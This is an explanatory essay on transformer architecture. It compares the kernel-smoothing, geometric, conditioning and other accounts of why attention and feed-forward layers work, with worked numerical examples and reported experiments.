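# Why transformer layers work: kernel smoothing, low-dimensional geometry, conditioning and rival explanations

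## What does a transformer layer compute, and what would explain why it works?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, by passing it through a stack of layers with the same structure. Nearly all large language models are transformers or close relatives. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Its network had one stack, the encoder, to process the source sentence and another, the decoder, to produce the translation one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the network handles as a unit. Most language models have since dropped the encoder. The basic training task of these decoder-only models is to assign a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far.

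The transformer design has lasted. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) compared GPT-2 (2019) with leading open models from 2024 and 2025 and found them structurally similar, with some parts replaced by newer versions. It is much less clear why the design works so well. Researchers have offered at least five explanations, some of which answer different questions. Comparing them requires understanding what one layer does, which takes a little linear algebra.

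### The linear algebra

A vector is a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions, so it measures similarity between vectors of similar length.

Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives another vector. Each number in the output is the dot product of the input with one column of the matrix. In this field, a "projection" means any multiplication by a learned matrix, often one whose output has fewer numbers than its input.

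The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If one matrix compresses 1,024 numbers into 64 and another expands them back to 1,024, their product has about a million entries but a rank of at most 64, because its output depends only on the 64 numbers in the middle.

A matrix turns a sphere of input vectors into an ellipsoid, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes relative to the sphere's radius. The condition number, written $\kappa$, is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. A matrix with a large $\kappa$ stretches some directions far more than others.

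This matters for training because of how gradient descent works. Training starts from random parameters and measures the loss, a number for how wrong the predictions are. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so each training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. Trouble comes when the loss has the shape of a long, narrow valley: a step small enough to be safe on the steep walls makes hardly any progress along the floor. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, cite a bound that puts this in numbers for a simplified model of training. After $t$ steps the loss is at most

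$$L_t \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t} L_0,$$

where $L_0$ is the starting loss and $\kappa$ is the condition number of a matrix that records how far a change fitted to one training example also alters the output for each of the others. With $\kappa = 10$, the bound guarantees a hundredfold cut in the loss after 44 steps. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$ it takes about 4,600.

### From tokens to the residual stream

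A model from *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is a convenient example because it is small and uses current components. It has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 360 million parameters. Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector of $d = 1{,}024$ numbers, called its embedding, and the first layer receives the text as a sequence of these vectors.

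Every layer then updates each token's vector twice. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, give the two updates for a typical recent model:

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

$$y = h + \text{FFN}(\text{Norm}(h))$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector as it enters the layer, $h$ is an intermediate result, and $y$ is the vector passed to the next layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward layer (FFN) transforms each token's vector separately. Norm rescales a vector before attention or the FFN uses it.

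The additions "$x\,+$" and "$h\,+$" are skip connections. Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer can affect a later one only by adding something to the stream that the later layer's matrices read.

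After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector once more, multiplies it by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and turns the scores into probabilities. Training lowers the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. Raising $e$ to the power of that average gives the perplexity, a common measure of error.

### Attention

An attention unit, or head, gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens before it and from the token itself. Stack the normalised token vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$. The head multiplies $X$ by three learned matrices to get queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, names that suggest looking something up in a table. In the example model each query, key and value has $d_k = 64$ numbers. The head's output is

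$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every query with every key, so row $i$ contains a score for how well each token's key matches token $i$'s query. The causal mask $M$ adds zero to the scores of token $i$ and earlier tokens, and minus infinity to the scores of later ones. Without the mask, the model could copy the next token during training instead of predicting it. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials in its row. The resulting weights add up to one, and are positive for token $i$ and earlier tokens and zero for later ones. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by $V$ averages the values using these weights.

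Vaswani and colleagues suspected that unscaled attention did badly with long keys because large scores made the gradients very small, so they divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries the scores typically have a size of about 8. Multiplying the three scores above by 8 pushes the largest weight above 0.999. Small changes to the scores then barely change the weights, which leaves gradient descent with very small gradients.

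A layer runs several heads in parallel, 16 in the example model, then concatenates their outputs and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of $W_O$ and adding up the results, so the heads act independently. They also distinguish the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which determine which tokens a head draws on, from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what it carries over from them. The product of each pair is a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of rank at most 64, so a single head uses only a small part of the residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues justified using several heads on the grounds that averaging blurs together information from different positions, and several different averages blur less than one.

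Nothing so far depends on word order. If the earlier tokens changed places, the weighted average would come out the same, so the model needs a separate signal for position. Vaswani and colleagues added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the embeddings. Most current models use rotary position embedding, which takes the numbers of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ have the dot product

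$$(qR_m)\cdot(kR_n) = q\,R_{m-n}\,k^{\top},$$

and the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are, whatever their absolute positions.

### The feed-forward layer and normalisation

The original feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants. In the original model the first matrix expanded 512 numbers to 2,048 and the second brought them back to 512. The step that zeroes the negative numbers, known as ReLU, is what makes the layer more than a single matrix, since two multiplications in a row with nothing in between would collapse into one.

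Most recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, which has three matrices and no constants:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}.$$

Here $\text{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so one projection of the input scales another. Many of the largest models replace the feed-forward layer with a "mixture of experts", a set of many such layers with a router that picks a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3, Raschka's example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at each step.

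Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range. The usual form today is RMSNorm, which *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes as the default in a range of frontier models:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The denominator is the typical size of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma_j$ is a learned scale for entry $j$. Before scaling by $\gamma_j$, every vector has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so vectors differ only in direction. The 2017 model used LayerNorm, an older variant that also subtracts the mean. That model normalised after each addition, while most later models normalise before attention and before the feed-forward layer.

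Of the example model's 360 million parameters, 327 million are in its 24 layers, and nearly all of the other 33 million are in the embeddings. Each layer has four attention matrices with 4.2 million parameters in total and three feed-forward matrices with 9.4 million. Although attention gets most of the discussion, about 70% of a layer's parameters are in the feed-forward part.

The feed-forward part and the normalisation vary little among open models, but attention varies a good deal. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 releases from 14 model families and finds no convergence on one design. Some models let a query consult only selected tokens, some compress the keys and values, and others mix attention with recurrent layers, which summarise earlier tokens in a fixed-size state. Raschka adds that OpenAI has not published full specifications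 for its recent models. An explanation that depends on the exact softmax formula covers fewer current systems than one that needs only skip connections and normalisation.

### Why the design needs an explanation

Nobody derived this layer from a theory. Vaswani and colleagues credit a co-author with trying "countless model variants", and the essay *You Could've Invented Transformers* attributes the discovery to a huge amount of trial and error. The essay also raises the question of which parts the network needs for its computation and which only make training easier.

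Gated feed-forward layers are the best-known case. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several gated versions with the plain one. A gated layer has an extra matrix, so he cut its inner width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters equal. After 524,288 training steps, the logarithm of perplexity on text outside the training data was 1.677 with the plain ReLU layer and 1.636 with the gated SwiGLU layer, a reduction of about 4 per cent in perplexity. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap in shorter runs, which he repeated four times, was at least five times the spread between runs. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

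Six years later, Lyu and colleagues still call the reasons for the advantage unclear, and Queiruga writes in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* that the field has mostly left it as an empirical discovery. The largest training runs also rely on unexplained fixes. DeepSeek's engineers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that sudden jumps in the loss disturbed the training of their 1.6-trillion-parameter model. They fixed this by choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters and by capping the numbers inside SwiGLU at 10, but they say they do not know why either helps.

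### Three meanings of "works"

A network can fail because no setting of its parameters computes the right function, because gradient descent never finds such a setting, or because the setting it finds performs well only on the training data. Saying that a design works means that it avoids one or more of these failures.

Expressive power is the capacity to represent the right function. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), recalls that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any reasonably smooth function if it has enough units and the right parameters. In principle, then, a far simpler design than the transformer could reproduce a modern language model. It is therefore more useful to compare designs by how many parameters they need to represent the functions that matter for language.

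Trainability is whether gradient descent, starting from random parameters, reaches good ones in a reasonable number of steps. Even a highly expressive network may not be trainable.

Generalisation is success on text that was not in the training data. A program that stored every training context with the token that followed it would make no avoidable errors on the training data, but it would have no basis for predicting the next token in a new context.

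Lyu and colleagues use a simple identity to keep part of this apart. Write $L_S$ for the loss on the training data and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ for the expected loss on new data from the same source. Then

$$L_{\mathcal{D}} = L_S + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_S).$$

The term in brackets is the generalisation gap. A low $L_S$ requires both expressive power and trainability, while a small gap means that the model generalises well. Shazeer's figures are all losses on held-out text, so they estimate $L_{\mathcal{D}}$. They show that gated layers help, but not whether they improve expressive power, trainability or generalisation.

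### The candidate explanations

The smoothing account holds that attention is a form of kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that estimates a value at one point by averaging known values, giving more weight to those at similar points. Shalizi argues for this reading and credits Tsai and colleagues with publishing it first, in 2019. It is primarily a claim about what a layer computes, and so about expressive power. It also bears on generalisation, because averaging over similar cases is a standard way to handle unseen cases.

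According to the geometric account, the vectors inside a transformer lie close to low-dimensional surfaces in a space with thousands of dimensions, and layers operate on those surfaces. That would make the task smaller than the parameter count suggests. The account mainly concerns generalisation and expressive power, the latter in the sense of economy.

The conditioning account tries to explain only why transformers can be trained. In this account, skip connections, normalisation and the scaling of attention scores serve to keep the condition numbers of the matrices that govern training from growing too large, so that gradient descent progresses at a similar rate in all directions.

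A fourth account is that transformer layers work largely because they multiply quantities computed from the input. Attention multiplies input-dependent weights by input-dependent values, and a gated layer multiplies two projections of the same vector. These products may let a layer represent some functions with far fewer parameters than a network that only adds and thresholds would need. This explanation concerns expressive power, although Lyu and colleagues attribute the benefit of gating to faster training.

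The fifth account is about generalisation in large neural networks of any kind. These networks often have more parameters than they need to fit their training data exactly, so they could fit it in countless ways. On this account, they still predict well on new data because regularisation, meaning anything in training that favours simpler or smoother functions, steers them towards better fits.

Two further views hold that there is less to explain than it seems. According to the lookup-table view, a trained transformer stores entries and retrieves them, with little computation in between. According to the purely statistical view, it captures only how often words occur together. Both are claims about which functions a transformer computes after training, and both predict that performance should fall as inputs move further from stored entries or familiar word patterns.

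### What evidence can tell them apart

The accounts can explain some of the same features after the fact. For example, the conditioning account explains the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ as a way to keep gradients from vanishing, while the smoothing account explains it as helping to set the bandwidth, which determines how quickly the weights fall off as similarity decreases. Both explanations fit the formula, so the formula is not evidence for one over the other.

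An ablation removes or changes one part of a model and measures the effect on performance. Vaswani and colleagues trained a version with a single large head in place of eight small ones, using the same amount of computation. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, fell from 25.8 to 24.9; with 32 very small heads it was 25.4. The number of heads therefore matters, but we can't tell from these scores whether one head was too weak to express the right function or just harder to train. An ablation is more informative when it reports training loss and generalisation gap separately. It also has to change one thing at a time. Raschka gives the example of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers showed that training became more stable after they moved the normalisation and also began to normalise queries and keys. Their published comparison combines the two changes, so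 their separate effects are unknown. Comparisons between finished models are even harder to interpret, because data and training methods differ as well.

Predicting a result in advance is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for a known one, especially if the prediction is a number. Queiruga derives from approximation theory that, on problems of reconstructing a known function, the error of a gated network should fall with the cube of the number of parameters, and that of a plain network only with the square. These exponents could turn out to be wrong, so they test the theory more than the claim that gated layers do better, which was already safe to make in 2020.

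The most demanding test of the theory is whether a design change that follows from it works. *DeepSeek-V4* contains a possible example. It starts from an existing idea, which widens the residual stream into several parallel copies (four in this model) and mixes them at every layer with a learned matrix. Stacks of many such layers were often unstable. A matrix with a singular value above 1 enlarges some vectors, and a long product of such matrices can enlarge them without limit. *DeepSeek-V4* therefore restricts the mixing matrices to non-negative ones whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Neither these matrices nor their products can have a singular value above 1. The reasoning came before the fix, unlike with the cap on the numbers inside SwiGLU. But the model also has a new form of attention and a different optimiser from its predecessor, so its good results alone don't show how much the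 constraint helped.

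## Is attention a form of kernel smoothing?

Kernel smoothing dates from 1964, when Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed it. Suppose a researcher has measured an output $y_i$ at each of several inputs $x_i$ and wants to estimate the output at a new input $x$. Averaging the outputs of a handful of nearest neighbours is a simple method, but it counts a very close neighbour and a fairly distant one equally. Nadaraya and Watson's estimate is

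$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x, x_j)}.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. It is never negative, and in the classical versions it is largest when the inputs are equal. The denominator makes the weights add up to one.

An attention head computes the same kind of average. For a token with query $q$, writing out the softmax gives

$$\text{head}(q) = \frac{\sum_i \exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})\, v_i}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},$$

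which is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator with $K(q,k) = \exp(q\cdot k/\sqrt{d_k})$. The parts correspond as follows:

| Nadaraya–Watson | Attention head |
|---|---|
| new input $x$ | query $q$ |
| known inputs $x_i$ | keys $k_i$ |
| known outputs $y_i$ | values $v_i$ |
| kernel $K(x, x_i)$ | exponential of the scaled score |
| division by the sum of the kernels | normalisation in softmax |
| choice of which data to include | causal mask |

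Tsai, Bai and colleagues first published the correspondence between attention and kernel smoothing in *Transformer Dissection* (2019), and Shalizi reached it independently in 2023. He starts with nearest neighbours, turns them into a weighted average, and obtains attention by choosing an exponential kernel with two learned matrices inside it.

Shalizi adds that the identity "takes nothing away from the incredibly impressive engineering accomplishment". He notes that many able researchers worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model. Those methods smoothed too, so smoothing alone can't explain why transformers succeed.

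### Temperature as bandwidth

Classical kernels usually depend on the distance between two inputs, while attention uses a dot product. For vectors of length one, the two are interchangeable. Let $t$ be the temperature, the number that divides the scores ($\sqrt{d_k}$ in the standard formula). For unit vectors,

$$|q-k|^2 = |q|^2 + |k|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k = 2 - 2\,q\cdot k,$$

and therefore

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{t}\right) = e^{1/t}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|q-k|^2}{2t}\right).$$

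The factor $e^{1/t}$ is the same for every key, so it cancels when softmax normalises the weights. This leaves a Gaussian kernel, a bell curve whose standard deviation $\sqrt{t}$ is the bandwidth $h$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. The derivation also holds with rotary position embedding, because rotating a vector does not change its length.

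Suppose a query and three keys all have unit length. The first key is identical to the query, the second is 60 degrees away and the third points in the opposite direction, so their dot products with the query are 1, 0.5 and −1. The keys' values are 10, 20 and 60.

| Temperature $t$ | Bandwidth $h$ | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 28.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57, 0.35, 0.08 | 17.4 |
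| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.000 | 10.07 |

At a high temperature, the head returns nearly the plain mean of the values, which is 30, while at a low temperature it returns nearly the value stored with the matching key, as a lookup table would. A head can therefore do anything between smoothing and lookup, depending on its temperature.

The queries and keys of an ordinary head vary in length. Then

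$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k}{t}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{|q|^2}{2t}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{|k|^2}{2t}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{|q-k|^2}{2t}\right).$$

The first factor is again the same for all keys, so it cancels. The second factor gives each key an extra weight of $\exp(|k|^2/2t)$, which depends on the key's length but not on the query. If $t = 8$ and two keys are equally far from the query but have squared lengths of 64 and 80, the longer key gets $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the shorter.

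Researchers disagree about how much the extra weight on long keys matters. Many recent models normalise queries and keys, mainly to stabilise training. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, argue that this step is mathematically necessary for softmax attention to be a proper smoother. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, consider it optional, since the extra weight can carry information about position and the scale can adjust the bandwidth to the data. An experiment by Tsai and colleagues supports the view that it is optional. They replaced the exponential kernel with one that depends only on distance, which removes the extra weight. The results changed little. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 24.13 instead of 24.10, and the BLEU score for German–English translation was 34.26 instead of 33.98. However, the distance kernel also had a somewhat different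 bandwidth, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing the weight.

The bandwidth depends strongly on the lengths of the queries and keys. If they had length one, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k} = 8$ would give a bandwidth of about 2.8, although no two unit vectors are more than 2 apart. The largest weight could then be at most 1.28 times the smallest. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) describes this failure in a simple attention layer applied to images. With 784 or 3,072 numbers per image and the standard scaling, the weights were nearly uniform, so the layer turned every image into almost the same average. This doesn't happen in language model heads because their queries and keys are longer. If the entries have a typical size of 1, vectors of 64 entries have length 8, and the bandwidth is about 0.35 when measured after rescaling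 the vectors to length one.

The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ therefore sets only a starting point for the bandwidth. Doubling every entry of $W_Q$ has the same effect as halving the temperature, so each head can learn a different bandwidth. The bandwidth can even differ between tokens, because a longer query vector sharpens the weights just as a lower temperature does.

Adjusting the temperature can matter more than changing the attention formula. *Continuum Attention* (2026) tested a replacement for softmax attention in small models that predict text byte by byte. The replacement beat softmax when both started at a temperature of 1, but softmax at a fixed temperature of 0.30 beat that version of the replacement. The first comparison alone would therefore have credited the new formula with a gain that a change in softmax's temperature could provide. When both methods used the same scaling, the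 replacement still did better, by about 2 per cent of the loss with contexts of 192 bytes and 4 per cent with 512.

### Bias, variance and several heads

Statisticians choose the bandwidth by balancing two kinds of error, bias and variance. A wide bandwidth increases bias because it includes values from inputs unlike the one in question, which pull the estimate away from the truth. A narrow bandwidth increases variance because the estimate depends on only a few values and is sensitive to their noise. In the example above, if the right answer is the matching key's value of 10, the output at $t = 1$ is too high by 7.4. At $t = 0.1$ this error almost disappears, but almost all the noise in that value reaches the output.

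The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* illustrates the balance with 40 noisy points scattered around a wavy curve. A bandwidth of 0.1 follows the noise in individual points, and a bandwidth of 2 flattens the curve towards a horizontal line. A bandwidth of 0.5 tracks it well except near the ends, where all the neighbours lie on one side. The chapter also gives a way to measure the variance. If each value has independent noise of variance $s^2$ and the weights are $\alpha_i$, the variance of the output is

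$$\frac{s^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}.$$

Here $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of keys in the average. For the three temperatures in the table it is 2.98, 2.19 and 1.01.

The best bandwidth shrinks with more data, because a narrower neighbourhood still contains enough points. For heads with normalised queries and keys, *Support-Conditioned Flow Matching Is Kernel Smoothing* (2026) derives a bias proportional to $t$ and a variance proportional to $t^{-(d_k-1)/2}/m$, where $m$ is the number of keys. Balancing bias and variance gives a mean squared error that falls as $m^{-4/(d_k+3)}$. With $d_k = 64$, halving this error would take about 110,000 times as many keys.

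No context is long enough for a head to smooth well over keys scattered through all 64 dimensions, and a longer text would barely improve its estimates. Smoothing can work well only if the keys occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries, or if training arranges them so that the relevant ones are easy to separate. The smoothing explanation therefore depends on the geometric one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) gives error rates that depend mainly on the dimension of the surface the data lie on. For a reasonably smooth function on a two-dimensional surface, the squared error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, however many coordinates each point has.

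With several heads, a layer smooths with several kernels at once. Shalizi is unsure why this helps. He suggests that the heads might act as building blocks for more complicated functions, or that combining them might compensate for each kernel being somewhat wrong, or that designers simply hope that one of the kernels will prove useful. Fokoué (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention as Ensemble Nadaraya-Watson Estimation*, develops the idea of combining imperfect estimators. If $H$ heads all estimate the same quantity and the layer averages them, the expected squared error is

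$$\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_h B_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_h V_h + \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{h\neq h'} C_{hh'},$$

where $B_h$ and $V_h$ are the bias and variance of head $h$, and $C_{hh'}$ is the covariance between two heads. Identical heads gain nothing from averaging, because their covariance makes up for the reduction in variance. Heads that make unrelated errors gain a lot. Fokoué concludes that the best heads have key projections at right angles to each other, and offers this as the reason why heads in trained models specialise.

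The decomposition is sound, but its application to transformers is doubtful. It assumes independent data and a single target that all the heads share, whereas each head in a real layer has its own value matrix and may extract something different. Perpendicular projections also don't remove all the covariance, because softmax weights are always positive and two heads that average the same noisy values therefore share some of the noise.

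### Changing the kernel

If attention is a smoother, decades of work on smoothing should suggest improvements. Tsai and colleagues tried the simplest change, a different kernel. Squaring the dot product instead of exponentiating it raised perplexity from 24.10 to 25.91. Training did not converge with the raw dot product, and they suspected this was because it can be negative, which violates the requirement that a kernel be nonnegative.

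Santos and colleagues changed the kernel because a Gaussian never reaches zero, so every token in the context gets some weight. Suppose one key matches the query and every other key scores 5 lower, so that each gets $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent, of the matching key's weight. The matching key then receives 70 per cent of the total weight if there are 64 other keys, but only 3.5 per cent if there are 4,096.

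Statisticians have long used kernels that drop to exactly zero beyond some distance, such as the Epanechnikov kernel, $K \propto \max(0,\, 1 - |q-k|^2/h^2)$. For unit vectors this is a straight-line function of the dot product, cut off at zero. Santos and colleagues show that choosing $h$ separately for each query, so that the weights add up to one without any division, gives exactly an existing alternative to softmax called sparsemax:

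$$\alpha_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{q\cdot k_i}{t} - \tau\right),$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set so that the weights sum to one. In the three-key example at $t = 1$, the threshold is 0.25, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the output is 12.5. The distant value of 60 has no influence at all. Raising the kernel to higher powers gives a family of methods between sparsemax and softmax. Keeping only the $k$ highest-scoring tokens and applying softmax to them, a common way to save computation, corresponds to a Gaussian kernel cut off after the $k$ nearest neighbours.

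They tested these kernels in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the transformer that uses the same vector as query and key and so performs kernel regression explicitly. The results depended on the task:

- On simple children's stories, the kernels with adaptive cut-offs had lower validation loss than softmax in models of one and eight layers. With twelve layers the difference nearly vanished.
- On artificial languages whose rules the model had to infer from examples in its context, accuracy after 1,000 training examples was 94.2 per cent with sparsemax and 93.9 with softmax. After 40,000 examples both reached 95.4.
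- In a recall task, models trained on sequences of 64 tokens faced much longer ones. At 16 times the training length, a kernel from the same family scored 0.89, against 0.68 for a Gaussian limited to the 32 nearest keys. At 64 times, the scores were 0.25 and 0.05.

The sparse kernels helped most in the recall task, where there are many irrelevant tokens, as expected from the reasoning about small weights. The other gains were slight. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the advantage faded at twelve layers, so it may not hold for larger models.

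The same experiment showed a bigger difference between Memory Mosaics and a standard transformer. After 1,000 examples of the artificial languages, the transformer's accuracy was 54.5 per cent, about 39 points below that of Memory Mosaics with the ordinary Gaussian kernel. By 2,500 examples it had almost caught up. Building kernel regression into the layer seems to help when data are scarce. But Memory Mosaics also forms keys and values differently and has no position embeddings, so the kernel form may not be the cause of the advantage.

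Kernel theory also provides a way to encode position, since the product of two kernels is itself a kernel. Tsai and colleagues multiplied a kernel for content by a kernel for position, instead of adding position vectors to token vectors as in the original method. Their method reached a perplexity of 24.28, against 30.97 for the original. It roughly matched the best design of the time, which reached 24.10, while using a third fewer parameters in attention.

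Bunks, Dixon and Di Giorgi (2025), in *Composing Kernel Models with Self-Attention*, went further and removed rotary embeddings in favour of explicit kernels. They multiplied the weight between positions $n$ and $i$ by

$$G = \sum_{m=1}^{8} \sigma_m^2\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{|n-i|}{\ell_m}\right)\exp\!\left(-2\alpha_m^2 \sin^2\frac{|n-i|}{\tau_m}\right).$$

The first exponential makes influence fade with distance, and the second makes it rise and fall periodically. Training sets the strength, decay length, amplitude and wavelength of each term, 32 numbers in all. In a four-layer model trained on 13 million characters of Dickens, the periodic kernels gave the lowest validation loss. A version with the decay alone came second, ahead of ordinary rotary embeddings and a variant with learned rotation angles.

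Some of the gain therefore comes from favouring recent characters, which probably helps more in a context of 256 characters than in a long document. Santos and colleagues found that a penalty on distant tokens consistently worsened their results on longer sequences. Bunks and colleagues want tests on larger corpora and with ordinary tokens before drawing conclusions.

### Changing what the kernel fits

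A weighted average is also the solution to a small regression problem. If a head must summarise all the values by one constant vector $\theta$, with errors counted according to the kernel weights $w_j$, it should minimise

$$\sum_j w_j\,|v_j - \theta|^2,$$

and the minimum is at $\theta = \sum_j w_j v_j / \sum_j w_j$, the output of attention. Statisticians call this a local constant fit. Wang and colleagues generalise the idea. In their account, many kinds of layer fit a function from keys to values on the tokens in the context and then evaluate it at the query. They call this test-time regression, because the fit happens anew each time the model runs. Layers differ in how they weight the tokens, which functions they allow and how thoroughly they carry out the fit.

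This puts attention and its recurrent competitors on one map. Linear attention, the basis of many layers with a fixed-size state, stores the matrix $M = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ and outputs $Mq$. The least-squares linear fit would be

$$\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1} q.$$

Linear attention leaves out the inverse, which takes a lot of computation, and so ignores correlations between the keys. Wang and colleagues say this is why it recalls information from the context less well. In their example, a text contains "Hakuna Matata" and later the word "Hakuna" again. A layer that has stored "Matata" as the value for "Hakuna" can supply the next word even if the phrase never occurred in training.

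The regression view also reveals a weakness in softmax attention. Its output is a weighted average, so it can't fall outside the range of the values being averaged. If keys at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line have values 10, 20 and 30, a smoother's estimate at position 4 will be below 30 at any bandwidth. Fitting a straight line through the nearby points gives 40. The textbook example had the same problem at the ends of its curve, and Zuo and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in many dimensions and when each token can use only earlier ones.

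Their local linear attention fits such a line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, around every query. They prove that, under idealised conditions, its squared error falls at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, where $n$ is the number of keys and $d$ their dimension. The error of a local constant fit can fall no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ when the function is steep at the boundary. For $d = 64$, both rates are too slow to mean much in a context of a thousand tokens, so the experiments are more informative.

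In one of these tests, a single untrained layer processed sequences of 1,024 key–value pairs, and the linear rule relating keys to values changed at intervals. Local linear attention improved with more examples of the current rule, but softmax attention did not. A layer that fitted one global linear rule was better only until the first change. In small trained models, local linear attention also had the lowest error on a similar regression task and the highest accuracy at recalling stored pairs. It brought no gain on tracking items through a series of swaps. Zuo and colleagues had expected this because tracking more swaps takes more steps, and the correction adds only a fixed amount of computation.

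The method needs much more computation than softmax attention because it solves a system of equations for every query. It was not originally tested in a large language model, but *Parallax* (2026) has since adapted it to language modelling.

### Where the analogy strains

In classical kernel smoothing, the researcher chooses a kernel that weights points by how close they are. In attention, the kernel depends on the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which are learned in training. Because these matrices differ, the weight token A gives to token B can differ from the weight B would give to A. A token may also give the most weight to a token unlike itself, as when a verb attends to its subject. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric kernel, including ones that violate the positivity condition on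 which much of kernel theory depends.

Asymmetry is a smaller problem for the kernel-smoothing account than it first appears. The Nadaraya–Watson formula needs only nonnegative weights, so it still works with an asymmetric kernel. Tsai and colleagues also saw little change when they forced the query and key matrices to be equal.

Learning the similarity matters more. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, identify it as the main difference between attention and older local regression. Local regression usually measures closeness on all the input variables, relevant or not, while attention can learn which of them help to predict the output. They fitted a separate weighted linear model around each case, using a similarity measure learned from the outcomes. This method beat a single global model on 11 of 12 standard data sets. Plain nearest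 neighbours, with no learned similarity, did worse than the global model on six of them. The methods differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that much of the benefit comes from learning what counts as similar.

A flexible kernel also weakens the claim that attention is smoothing. Any positive weighting of pairs can serve as a kernel, so a head could put its weight almost anywhere and still qualify as smoothing. The formula does prevent a single head from giving a token negative weight. It also scores each key against the query without regard to the other keys, except in the final normalisation, so two nearly identical keys count twice. *Cubit* (2026) replaces attention with kernel ridge regression, which avoids the double counting by solving for all the keys together.

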